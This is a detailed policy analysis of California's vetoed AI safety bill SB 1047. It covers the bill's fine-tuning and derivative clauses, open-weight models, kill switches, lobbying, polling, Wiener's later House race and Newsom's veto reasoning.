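Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its duties never took effect. A rise or fall in investment in California's AI startups in 2025 and 2026 therefore would not show whether the bill would have harmed them. Testing the forecast would require comparing California with an otherwise identical state where Newsom had signed the bill.

Investors knew in the months before the veto that SB 1047 might become law, so funding in that period offers weak evidence of how the bill affected startups. NVCA reported that California's AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, including $31 billion in 2024 by early August. The previous four years averaged $32 billion, so startups had already raised almost as much as in a typical full year, although the bill had been before the legislature since February. The threat of the bill evidently did not stop investment. But the AI boom may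 have hidden a smaller effect, some investors probably expected the bill to fail, and a single $10 billion deal would account for a third of the 2024 total.

Relocation is just as hard to interpret. To show that California was already losing technology companies, Andreessen Horowitz cited moves and expansions by Apple, HP and Tesla, and a fall in technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. All of this happened before Wiener introduced the bill. Companies had other reasons to leave and still do, so a startup's departure in 2026 is evidence about AI regulation only if something connects the two, such as a board document or a lease signed after a lawyer's warning.

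SB 53 can provide data on actual compliance costs, but these will be lower than SB 1047's would have been because SB 53 requires less of developers. The data will be least informative about the imaginary startup above, which SB 53 exempts from most of its requirements. Even for a large developer, the relevant figure is what it spends beyond the testing and security it would have paid for anyway, which its total safety budget does not show.

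## The claim that it would end open AI models

LeCun's prediction that startups would die depended on SB 1047 stopping companies from publishing the weights of the large models that many startups build on. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and said that people had downloaded it 20 million times by August, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Open weights were the hardest case for the bill because a developer gives up control of them when it publishes them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, since anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Yet the bill would have required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

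### Who answered for a modified copy

Under SB 1047's enrolled text, the company that trained a covered model also had duties concerning the model's derivatives, including unmodified copies on strangers' computers. The people who made those copies had no duties of their own.

Responsibility passed from the original developer to someone who fine-tuned the model only when the fine-tuning was large enough to create a new covered model. Sunny Gandhi wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats from one of the bill's sponsors, that this happened once the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This omitted a second condition, that the fine-tuning use at least 3×10^25 operations, which cost about $42 million in the earlier example. A company could therefore spend $20 million fine-tuning someone else's model and leave the original developer responsible for the result.

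Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for another sponsor, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill counted only the fine-tuning a startup did itself, because a startup often can't tell how much fine-tuning an open model had before its release. He expected courts to stop several people from splitting up a run to stay under the threshold. The enrolled text's definition of a "person" included a group "acting in concert", which supports his view.

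Several duties, including reporting incidents and protecting against unsafe modification, applied only to copies the developer controlled. For copies controlled by others, the developer's compliance depended almost entirely on how it had tested and safeguarded the model before release.

The testing duty covered far more than fine-tuning. The bill defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, including giving it tools, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. A developer could have tested for such changes as an attacker would make them, by fine-tuning a copy until it stopped refusing, connecting it to the internet and other tools, and measuring how much it helped with a weapon or a cyberattack. The developer would have had a good case for publishing if the modified copy added little to what an ordinary person could already find, but if it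 helped a great deal, the official version's refusals would have done little to support that case.

### The clause on cheap fine-tuning

The bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it included fine-tuning of up to 3×10^25 operations only if the cost exceeded $10 million, which excludes almost all fine-tuning. The table applies this wording to three jobs at $2 per chip-hour, assuming no other changes to the copy.

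| Spent on fine-tuning | Operations | Status of the result, read literally | Who has duties concerning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3.6×10^22 | Neither a derivative nor a covered model | Nobody directly |
| $20 million | 1.4×10^25 | Derivative | The original developer |
| $50 million | 3.6×10^25 | New covered model | The company that fine-tuned it |

It is hard to see why a legislature would want both of the first two results. The original developer would have had to guard against another company's $20 million project, over which it had no say, but not against the cheap removal of its safeguards, which is much easier to foresee.

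Lawyers who summarized the bill disagreed about the clause on derivatives. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated it almost word for word and did not comment on cheaper fine-tuning. Pillsbury listed any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative, with no minimum cost. Inside Global Tech wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which reverses the computation test and describes a new covered model. The same post listed "modified" copies as derivatives without qualification. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's supporters, likewise counted any "modified version". Zvi Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, wrote that fine-tunes under $10 million stayed the original developer's responsibility.

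The clause's history suggests that they were right about its intention. The bill set no minimum cost for a derivative in June, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, or in July, according to Foley & Lardner. Calvin presented the $10 million figure, added in August, as protection for people who fine-tune models. He did not suggest in his overview that it would relieve original developers of responsibility for cheap changes. The drafters probably added the same cost phrase to the definitions of a covered model and a derivative. It kept small fine-tuners from becoming developers under the first definition and excluded their copies from the second.

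A court could have avoided the literal result in several ways. The bill required courts to read it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a duty to test for removed safeguards makes little sense if the law doesn't cover copies without them. The state could also have argued that a copy counted as a derivative under a separate clause, because almost any working model is combined with other software. But if that argument always worked, the cost limit would mean nothing, and judges usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The developer could have pointed to the bill's plain words and argued that a company facing large penalties should be able to rely on them.

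How someone removed the safeguards might also have mattered. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Editing the weights directly, without new data, would not have been fine-tuning, so the modified copy would have counted as a derivative no matter how much the work cost.

### Switching off a published model

Critics often said that SB 1047 required a "kill switch", which nobody could build into model weights that other people run on their own machines. Li wrote in August that the requirement would "devastate" the open-source community, and a letter from University of California academics made the same claim, according to Lovely. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Lofgren told Wiener that developers would have to add kill switches to their AI systems.

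The wording at the time left some room for this reading. In June, legislators had amended the bill so that developers had to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, and the Assembly's privacy committee assured people that models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". But as Brookings pointed out, the June text also required the shutdown of "a covered model" without mentioning control. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit on derivatives should have protected people who downloaded one, but a worried developer could read the two phrases together and conclude otherwise. Wiener told Lovely that he had never meant the rule to cover released models. The final amendments limited the requirement to covered models, as well as derivatives, that the developer controlled.

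The bill did not define "control." The term clearly covered copies on the developer's own servers and excluded those on a stranger's laptop. A copy that a cloud company hosted under a contract with the developer might have been harder to classify, since the developer could have had a right to order its removal but no technical means of switching it off.

Mowshowitz called the limit a special exception for open models. He thought it could be a serious problem in practice, because nobody could turn off every copy of a published model that turned out to be dangerous. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required less, even of developers that kept their weights private. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would only have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

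### A $150 million model and a $50,000 change

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computation to train a model and publishes the weights. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 1.08×10^26 operations, so SB 1047 covers the model. Someone else spends $50,000 removing its safeguards. A criminal group then uses the altered copy to get precise instructions for attacking California's power grid, and the attack causes $600 million in damage. The attorney general sues the company that trained the original model.

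The state would first have to show that the attack caused a critical harm. The damage is large enough and the target is critical infrastructure, but the harm must also come from a covered model or a derivative. The company would argue that the altered copy was neither, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The state could dispute that reading, or it could argue that the original model materially enabled the attack, since the knowledge that made the instructions useful was already in the weights and the $50,000 of fine-tuning only removed the refusals. That argument would work even if the court read the derivative clause literally, so the drafting mistake would probably have made the case harder but not defeated it.

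Next, the state would have to show that publishing the weights made a material difference. Calvin says the original developer would not be responsible if, for example, a malicious actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. A group with $50,000 could not have built this model, but the developer would have a strong defense if the group could have downloaded an equally capable one from another company or found the same instructions in an ordinary web search.

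Proving that the release enabled the attack would still not be enough, because the attorney general could sue only for a violation of the bill. Suppose a developer strips the safeguards from its own model before release, has security experts test it against realistic targets, and finds that it offers little more help than existing tools. That developer has good evidence of reasonable care, even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong. Another developer could release an equally capable model and get a different result in court if it tested only the version that refuses, knowing that anyone can remove the refusals. It would have failed to test the modification it had most reason to expect, and its competitors' protocols would probably show that others tested for it.

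The first developer would not be completely safe. The bill also prohibited release if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without mentioning how careful the developer had been. The state could argue that the risk had been unreasonable all along and that careful tests had missed it. A judge would probably assess the risk from what people could have known at the time of release, but would find it hard to ignore a $600 million attack.

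Finally, to collect a penalty for harm that had already happened, the state would need to show that the violation caused the harm. If the second developer could prove that proper tests would have found nothing alarming, its failure to run them did not cause the attack. If the state succeeded on every point, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $15 million, 10% of the computation cost. Damages could be far larger, up to the $600 million loss and possibly more if the court awarded punitive damages.

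### Whether anyone could release such a model

Meta had the most at stake. In June 2024, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In August, another Meta representative, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was hard to fix by editing. Prominent machine learning researcher Andrew Ng said at a Y Combinator event in July that he would struggle to know how to comply. LeCun warned that without open models there would be no academic research on large models. Caltech researchers quoted by Brookings thought it "virtually impossible" to rule out every harmful use.

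In a letter on August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, objected to the tests the bill then required, which had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. They argued that naming such tests would be difficult or impossible, particularly for derivative models. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also wanted everyone involved in building and using a model to share risk management, according to what each could do.

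The sponsors and their allies replied that the bill never required a guarantee. Even the earlier text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and the August amendments changed the standard to reasonable care and loosened the testing requirement. The word processor comparison fails because an ordinary ransom note is not a critical harm, and a criminal can write one without the software.

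These replies answer the claim that compliance was impossible, but only partly answer the claim that companies would stop publishing model weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written by a journalist with a computer science degree, argued in July that large companies and their lawyers are cautious. If a law has several plausible readings and one could cost millions, a good lawyer will advise the client to avoid the risk. For Meta, that would mean keeping the weights of any covered model private.

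The same article discussed whether a developer could defend a release by pointing to its benefits. People can turn a truck into a bomb, but nobody thinks truck makers should have to certify that this won't happen. A model that helps attackers find weaknesses in software may help defenders even more. Mowshowitz was sure that reasonable care means weighing risks against benefits, and negligence law generally supports him. The bill's list of factors did not mention the benefits of release, but it did not limit courts to those factors. A developer could have made the argument, though no court had decided how much good a published model must do to justify a small chance of mass casualties.

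Developers of open models also had less reason to accept legal risk than developers that sold access to theirs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified giving Llama away by citing indirect gains, such as the billions of dollars Meta saved when suppliers standardized on its open hardware designs. Those gains are real but hard to weigh against a possible $600 million claim. The risk also lasts, because a developer that finds a problem in a published model can warn people but cannot withdraw the model.

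Mowshowitz accepted that SB 1047 could stop a model's release if publishing it would substantially raise the risk of a critical harm and the developer could not reduce that risk through reasonable care. He thought such a model should stay private. Brookings also acknowledged that a jury might find it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but argued that the bill mattered only to the extent that existing negligence law did not already lead to the same result. The bill would have made some difference, because it weakened the defense that a developer has no duty to prevent other people's crimes.

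SB 1047 would not have ended open AI models, though critics were right that it could have discouraged some open releases, including a few that would have turned out to be harmless. Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open model Meta had released by July 2024, was trained with less than half the computation needed for the bill to cover it, and anyone could have gone on publishing and modifying models of that size. The bill would have affected only later and more expensive models, mostly those that were dangerous without their safeguards or whose developers could not tell whether they were.

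Understanding AI predicted that if the cost of training frontier models rose well above $100 million, the bill might lead companies to keep their best models closed and publish only much weaker ones. It also predicted that if developers learned to train strong models for less than that, the bill would have little effect overall, including on open models.

### Open models without the law

Events after the veto cannot show what the bill would have done, only what happened to open models for other reasons. In 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and Chinese developers had made many of the strongest open ones. Meta, which had warned that the bill would burden open developers, made its own flagship model closed.

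SB 1047 cannot have caused Meta's decision, because no such law was in force. If Newsom had signed the bill, the decision would have looked like proof that the critics were right, since they had predicted it and had Meta most in mind. Zuckerberg had always based his case for open models on Meta's commercial interests, and a company can change its view of those. The bill might still have affected Meta had it become law, because legal risk could have brought the decision forward or led the company to keep more of its models private.

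Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a tenth of the computation needed to reach SB 1047's main threshold. At least one major open model would therefore have fallen outside the bill, which weakens opponents' prediction that it would have destroyed the supply of open models startups depend on. But the bill would also have done nothing about any risks that model poses.

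Legally, a Chinese developer whose model crossed both thresholds would have had the same duties as Meta, but California would have found it much harder to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States. American companies that obeyed the law might then have held back models while foreign competitors published similar ones. Startups would still have had open models to build on, but more often Chinese ones.

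The four-month gap also affects how much the bill could have improved safety. If one developer withheld a dangerous model and another published an equally capable one four months later, the first developer's caution would have delayed public access by four months. That time could be valuable for fixing vulnerable software or preparing other defenses. But the gap describes general performance, and open models could be further behind, or closer, in the skills needed for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

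## Who supported the bill and who opposed it

At SB 1047's first hearing, in April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents, all business associations, including CalChamber, Chamber of Progress and the technology trade group TechNet. It listed 41 supporters, including the three sponsors. Most were AI safety groups or small technology companies, and one was a labor organization, a district council of iron workers. The list counts a student club the same as a union, so its length is a poor measure of political strength. No leading AI developer appeared on either side, but Lovely reported in August that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet.

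Some opponents at the bill's June 18 Assembly committee hearing came from well outside the AI industry. According to the CalMatters transcript, lobbyists for small businesses and for fuel and convenience stores opposed the bill, and one for life sciences companies asked for an exemption. The Service Employees International Union supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support it if it was amended.

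### Different reasons on the same side

The sponsors wanted the bill for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety worried about catastrophe, and told senators that hundreds of experts and executives had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California Action was more concerned with market power. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favor some customers over others, so it wanted the bill's rules on published prices and price discrimination. The final text had neither rule, but the group's affiliate, Economic Security Project Action, still campaigned for Newsom to sign it. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, objected that a few companies were shaping her generation's future without its consent.

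Opponents also had different things at stake. OpenAI, Google and Meta expected to train models large enough for the bill to cover. Venture investors worried about the startups they had invested in, and many academics depended on open models. A small San Diego company that forecasts weather for farmers and wineries sent a witness to the June hearing. The witness admitted that the bill would not cover the company's model, but feared that someone else's misuse could shut down a larger model that small companies had built on.

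Even the three researchers often called the godfathers of modern AI disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta, warned in July that it could harm research, according to *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*.

Some employees of AI companies publicly disagreed with their employers. Two days after OpenAI came out against the bill, former employees responded in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), warning that companies racing to build more capable AI might create systems that posed a risk of critical harm. On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom supporting the bill. The signers were a small, self-selected fraction of those companies' staffs, so the letter doesn't show what most employees thought. A researcher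 at one leading company told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety "seem broadly supportive."

The companies were also divided. Microsoft was officially neutral, though its lobbyist told Lovely that it preferred a national law. Anthropic took a middle position and cautiously favored the bill after the August amendments.

Elon Musk endorsed the bill on August 26, a moment that *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) called "a crucial juncture". He had publicly insulted Wiener the month before, so personal loyalty is an unlikely explanation. He had also warned about AI for at least a decade. The bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI as on its competitor OpenAI, which makes it less likely that he supported it to burden OpenAI.

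### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's answer

On August 21, a week before the Assembly vote, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing and releasing frontier systems safely, but he opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should do the regulating. He wrote about this at length and included little about startups or open models.

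Kwon's main argument was that most experts on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered by SB 1047 work for federal defense, intelligence and science agencies. If states hired from the same small pool, he argued, they would weaken the federal effort without building a good one of their own. He also said that the choice between open and closed models affects export controls and investment rules, which Washington handles, and that different state laws would slow American companies down while they competed with China. He still saw a role for states in matters such as deepfakes, biased hiring software, data centers and power plants.

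He also repeated a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the idea of an exodus when Lovely asked them about it for The American Prospect, and one called it "complete nonsense."

Wiener had answered the federal argument at the June hearing, and he gave the same answer after the letter. He agreed that a federal law would be better, but he didn't believe one was coming. He told the Assembly committee that Congress had passed no significant technology legislation since the 1990s, apart from a law to ban TikTok. California had already acted without Congress on data privacy and net neutrality, and Wiener had written the net neutrality law. When a committee member asked what harm there would be in waiting, he replied that legislators had waited on privacy and social media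 until the damage was done. As the bill passed the Assembly, Bloomberg reported him as saying that California had a responsibility to lead while Congress did not act (Ghaffary, 2024).

The two sides agreed on which government would ideally regulate frontier models but disagreed about what California should do in the meantime. Kwon's letter named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, but did not really address that disagreement. One bill would have given congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third would have paid for AI education. As the letter describes them, none would have required a company to test a model before releasing it. President Biden's executive order came closer to such a requirement. According to the industry coalition that opposed SB 1047, the order required developers of the riskiest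 models to notify the government when training them and to share the results of safety tests. But Lovely pointed out that Republicans had promised to reverse it.

Kwon's argument about expertise was stronger. A state attorney general has no obvious way to know whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, and the evidence may be classified. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by requiring companies to write their own protocols and tying the state's audit rules and guidance to federal standards. But the attorney general would still have had to decide when a company's judgment was bad enough to justify a lawsuit.

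*SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on LessWrong, suggests testing whether jurisdiction was OpenAI's real objection by asking if the company would support an identical bill in Congress, with federal agencies in place of state ones. The post also quotes Max Tegmark, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, asking Kwon to list specific rules he would accept. Kwon's letter does not list any.

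The same test separates critics who often appeared together. Those who think AI catastrophes are science fiction have no reason to want this bill from Congress either, while those who regard them as a national security problem should want it, or something like it, soon. Lofgren called the risks hypothetical and the science of AI safety immature, but she also wanted the federal government to handle the subject. These views are compatible if one thinks federal scientists should study the risk before anyone legislates. Wiener and two of the sponsors' leaders told Lovely they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction.

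Trade associations also argued for a federal approach. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on behalf of several groups, called for a national approach and said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. It cited the voluntary commitments that many of the groups' members had made to the White House as evidence that a national approach was already under way.

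*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) concluded that supporters and opponents generally wanted both innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how imminent the harms were. That describes the dispute between Hinton and LeCun well, but it describes OpenAI's opposition less well, since Kwon's letter did not claim that the harms were unlikely.

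### How the wording moved the polls

Supporters and opponents both cited polls to claim that the public agreed with them. Most Californians had probably never thought about the bill before a pollster described it to them, so their answers depended heavily on the description.

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 77% of respondents supported requiring companies to test the most powerful AI systems for safety before releasing them, and to add "reasonable safeguards" to any system that could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The question did not mention any costs or objections. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the poll.

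Another sponsor used almost the same wording in a September poll. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which YouGov conducted, found 78% support. The result barely changed, even though the legislature had rewritten much of the bill between the two polls and the second sample came from the whole country instead of California. This suggests that people were responding to the description and not to the bill itself. Economic Security Project Action's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), took its headline figure from a follow-up question that let people answer only "sign it" or "reject it." On the main question, 10% had said they were not sure.

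CalChamber publicized a poll whose wording leaned much further the other way, against the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) first told respondents that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years. Respondents were then told that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", make small startups pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and perhaps drive companies away. This description included no arguments for the bill, and only 28% of respondents supported it.

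Wiener accused the pollster of describing "a made-up bill no one is authoring." A CalChamber representative told Lovely that the poll question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The bill would have allowed fines of that size, but it would not have covered an ordinary small startup.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, gave people arguments from both sides in its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The opponents' arguments included red tape, companies leaving California, and harm to small and open-source developers. Critics still distrusted AIPI's polling, so in September it wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

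| Dates in 2024 | Poll | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | In favor only | 77% | Not reported |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August 9–12 | Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered U.S. voters | In favor only | 78% | 12% |
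| September 13–14 | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The joint poll is the best evidence of the five because a critic helped word it, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. But opinions were not deep, as 38% of people in AIPI's July survey were unsure how their legislators should vote on the bill, even after hearing the arguments.

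An AIPI poll from early August found that 69% of voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. AIPI presented this as a public mandate against Anthropic's amendments. But few respondents can have had a view on the bill's enforcement clauses before they were polled, so it is hard to read much into polls about such details.

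Poll results on the dispute between Kwon and Wiener also depended on how the question was worded. When Rosenblatt asked where AI policy was best addressed, respondents chose the federal level over the state level by 51% to 25%. The joint poll asked whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive or leave the matter to Washington, and respondents preferred that California lead by 47% to 34%. The two results are compatible, since a person can prefer a federal law and still want a state law until there is one.

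In the summer of 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, which was not a party to the fight, surveyed 1,601 California adults through YouGov about the general idea behind the bill. It concluded that Californians wanted the government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems and detailed plans for preventing harm, and wanted industry to help write the guidelines.

### Democrats, donations and lobbyists

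In the joint poll, 68% of Democrats supported SB 1047, compared with 53% of Republicans. Democrats in the legislature voted for it in large numbers, but several of the state's best-known Democrats opposed it, including San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

Lofgren began her August 7 letter to Wiener by saying that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. Pelosi issued a statement against it the next day. Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that this appeared to be the first time in Pelosi's decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat.

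Lovely, who favored the bill, suggested that money helped explain this. He examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of the letter's first three signers, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill accounted for $4.2 million, nearly half of those contributors' total. Google was the largest source, with almost $1 million, and Lofgren's daughter worked on its legal team. Pelosi's household had reported between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

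These figures show that the members had financial ties to the industry, but they are weak evidence of why the members opposed the bill. All three signers represented parts of Silicon Valley, and the totals include donations from the companies' employees, many of whom presumably lived in their districts. A representative from there would probably receive technology money and hear technology companies' arguments whatever she thought of SB 1047. The figures also cover the members' entire careers, and most of that time was before anyone proposed such a law.

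Critics accused Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of speaking for "little tech" while owning shares in big companies. Both had invested in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz also had a stake in Facebook, where its cofounder Marc Andreessen sat on the board. Those investments weaken their claim to speak only for small companies. But Andreessen Horowitz had also argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. If it believed that, its stake in OpenAI gave it a reason to support the bill.

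Supporters had ties to the industry too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had helped write SB 1047 and was also a safety adviser to Musk's xAI. He wrote in Time that Musk endorsed the bill days after the two had discussed it. The connection gave a co-sponsor unusual access to an important endorser, but the bill would also have raised xAI's costs.

OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, according to Ghaffary. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, hired someone with close ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner was where Newsom had broken the state's pandemic rules. Hiring lobbyists with connections to Newsom made sense because the bill had passed its early votes easily and the governor was the opponents' best remaining chance to stop it. The supporters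 also had professional help, including a representative of the firm Tratten-Price who spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the June hearing.

### Wiener's run for Congress

Two years after the veto, Wiener ran for the House seat that Pelosi was giving up after almost 40 years. He led the June 2026 primary with 41.3% with about half the votes counted, according to SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026). Connie Chan, a progressive member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had 28.6%. Saikat Chakrabarti, a technology entrepreneur who funded his own expensive campaign, came third and was eliminated.

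Pelosi had endorsed Chan in May. Many people saw the endorsement as a rebuke to Wiener for announcing his candidacy before she announced her retirement, which is a more ordinary explanation than her opposition to SB 1047. CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes* notes that timing and describes Wiener as a longtime ally of Pelosi. Labor also backed Chan, so the unions did not take the same sides in the race as they had over the bill.

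Chan conceded on November 4, the day after the general election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported that Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted. Chan expected the margin to narrow.

In his victory statement, Wiener said that people, "not massive corporations," should decide what works for the country, "including on AI." He also listed housing, health care, energy and trains, so the result was not a referendum on SB 1047. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 47% of Californians had said that a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for the legislator and 16% less likely. Wiener's victory does show that writing the bill had not ended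 his career in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters. He will now serve in Congress, which OpenAI had told him should make the rules on AI.

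## The governor's veto and the reasons he gave

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted more of Wiener's case than many of the bill's opponents did. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with people who thought a state should stay out of a subject that touches national security. He thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, and so rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He did not mention startups, open-weight models or legal liability, the subjects of the investors' arguments.

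The governor objected to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He thought that a size threshold would miss dangerous small models, that the bill ignored what people used a system for, and that it lacked an empirical basis.

### Small models and a false sense of security

SB 1047 applied only to models above its computation and cost thresholds. Newsom argued that such a law could make the public think the state had AI under control, while "smaller, specialized models" might prove equally or more dangerous. He gave no example of such a model. He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation that serves the public.

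Those two complaints seem to conflict. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Newsom had found the bill both "insufficiently broad" and "overly sweeping". Wiener summarized the veto message as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the message line by line, thought it obvious that a lower threshold would not have made Newsom more likely to sign.

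Someone can consistently object that a size threshold covers both too much and too little. The bill would have applied in full to a developer whose very large model only drafted replies to customers, but not to one that trained a small model on data about pathogens. Newsom said the key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by "the system's actual risks", so he probably wanted a different kind of test, which would add some models to the bill's coverage and remove others. He did not propose one, so nobody can tell whether his version would have covered more or fewer developers than Wiener's.

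The worry about false security needs more support than he gave it. Suppose that covered models accounted for half of the risk of an AI catastrophe and that the bill would have cut their share by a fifth. To cancel that gain, public complacency would have had to raise the risk from all other models by a fifth. That could happen if, for example, legislators refused to consider any more AI bills because they thought SB 1047 had dealt with the problem, but this seems unlikely given that they had just passed more than a dozen.

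Newsom could also have raised the objection earlier, since every version of the bill since February had selected models mainly by computation. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while the bill could still be amended. The legislature could have passed a rule for large models first and extended it later, although critics who feared a general slowdown expected it to do that.

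### Regulating uses instead of models

Newsom's second objection was that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions - so long as a large system deploys it."

This was misleading about who would have had duties. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties, because they fell on the model's developer. Those duties were largely the same whether the developer's customers ran shops or power stations. Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill did not restrict functions, but he overstated the case when he wrote that a developer was "in the clear" once it had safely released a model, because the audits, annual statements and incident reports would have continued for as long as people used the model.

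The bills Newsom did sign give a better idea of the approach he preferred. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release his office issued on the day of the veto, counts 17 AI bills signed in 30 days, although it lists 18. One requires health insurers that use AI to review treatment to consider each patient's circumstances, and bars them from letting AI replace a medical provider's decision. Another requires clinics to tell patients when AI has written a message about their care. Others deal with deepfakes in political advertising and with digital replicas of dead performers. A few put duties on developers, such as publishing information about training data, but none requires them to test whether their models could help cause a catastrophe.

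The two approaches lead to different results in cases like these.

| Case | SB 1047 | A rule based on use |
|---|---|---|
| A model above both thresholds answers customer-service questions | The developer has all the duties | Few duties or none |
| The same model helps run a power grid | The developer has the same duties | The grid operator has duties |
| A small model sorts medical records | No duties | The hospital has duties |
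| A criminal uses a large model to plan an attack | The developer must have tested for this before release | The criminal breaks the rule |
| A spy steals a large model before its release | The developer must have protected it | The rule does not apply, because nobody has deployed the model |

The last two cases are the main problem with regulating AI by how it is used. Mowshowitz argued that people can quickly put a sufficiently general model to any purpose, so banning certain uses gives little protection against terrorists or hostile governments. He also worried about models that act on their own, which rules for users would not restrain. A company that uses a dangerous model only in its own research might never count as deploying it, but SB 1047's duties began before training and covered most internal use.

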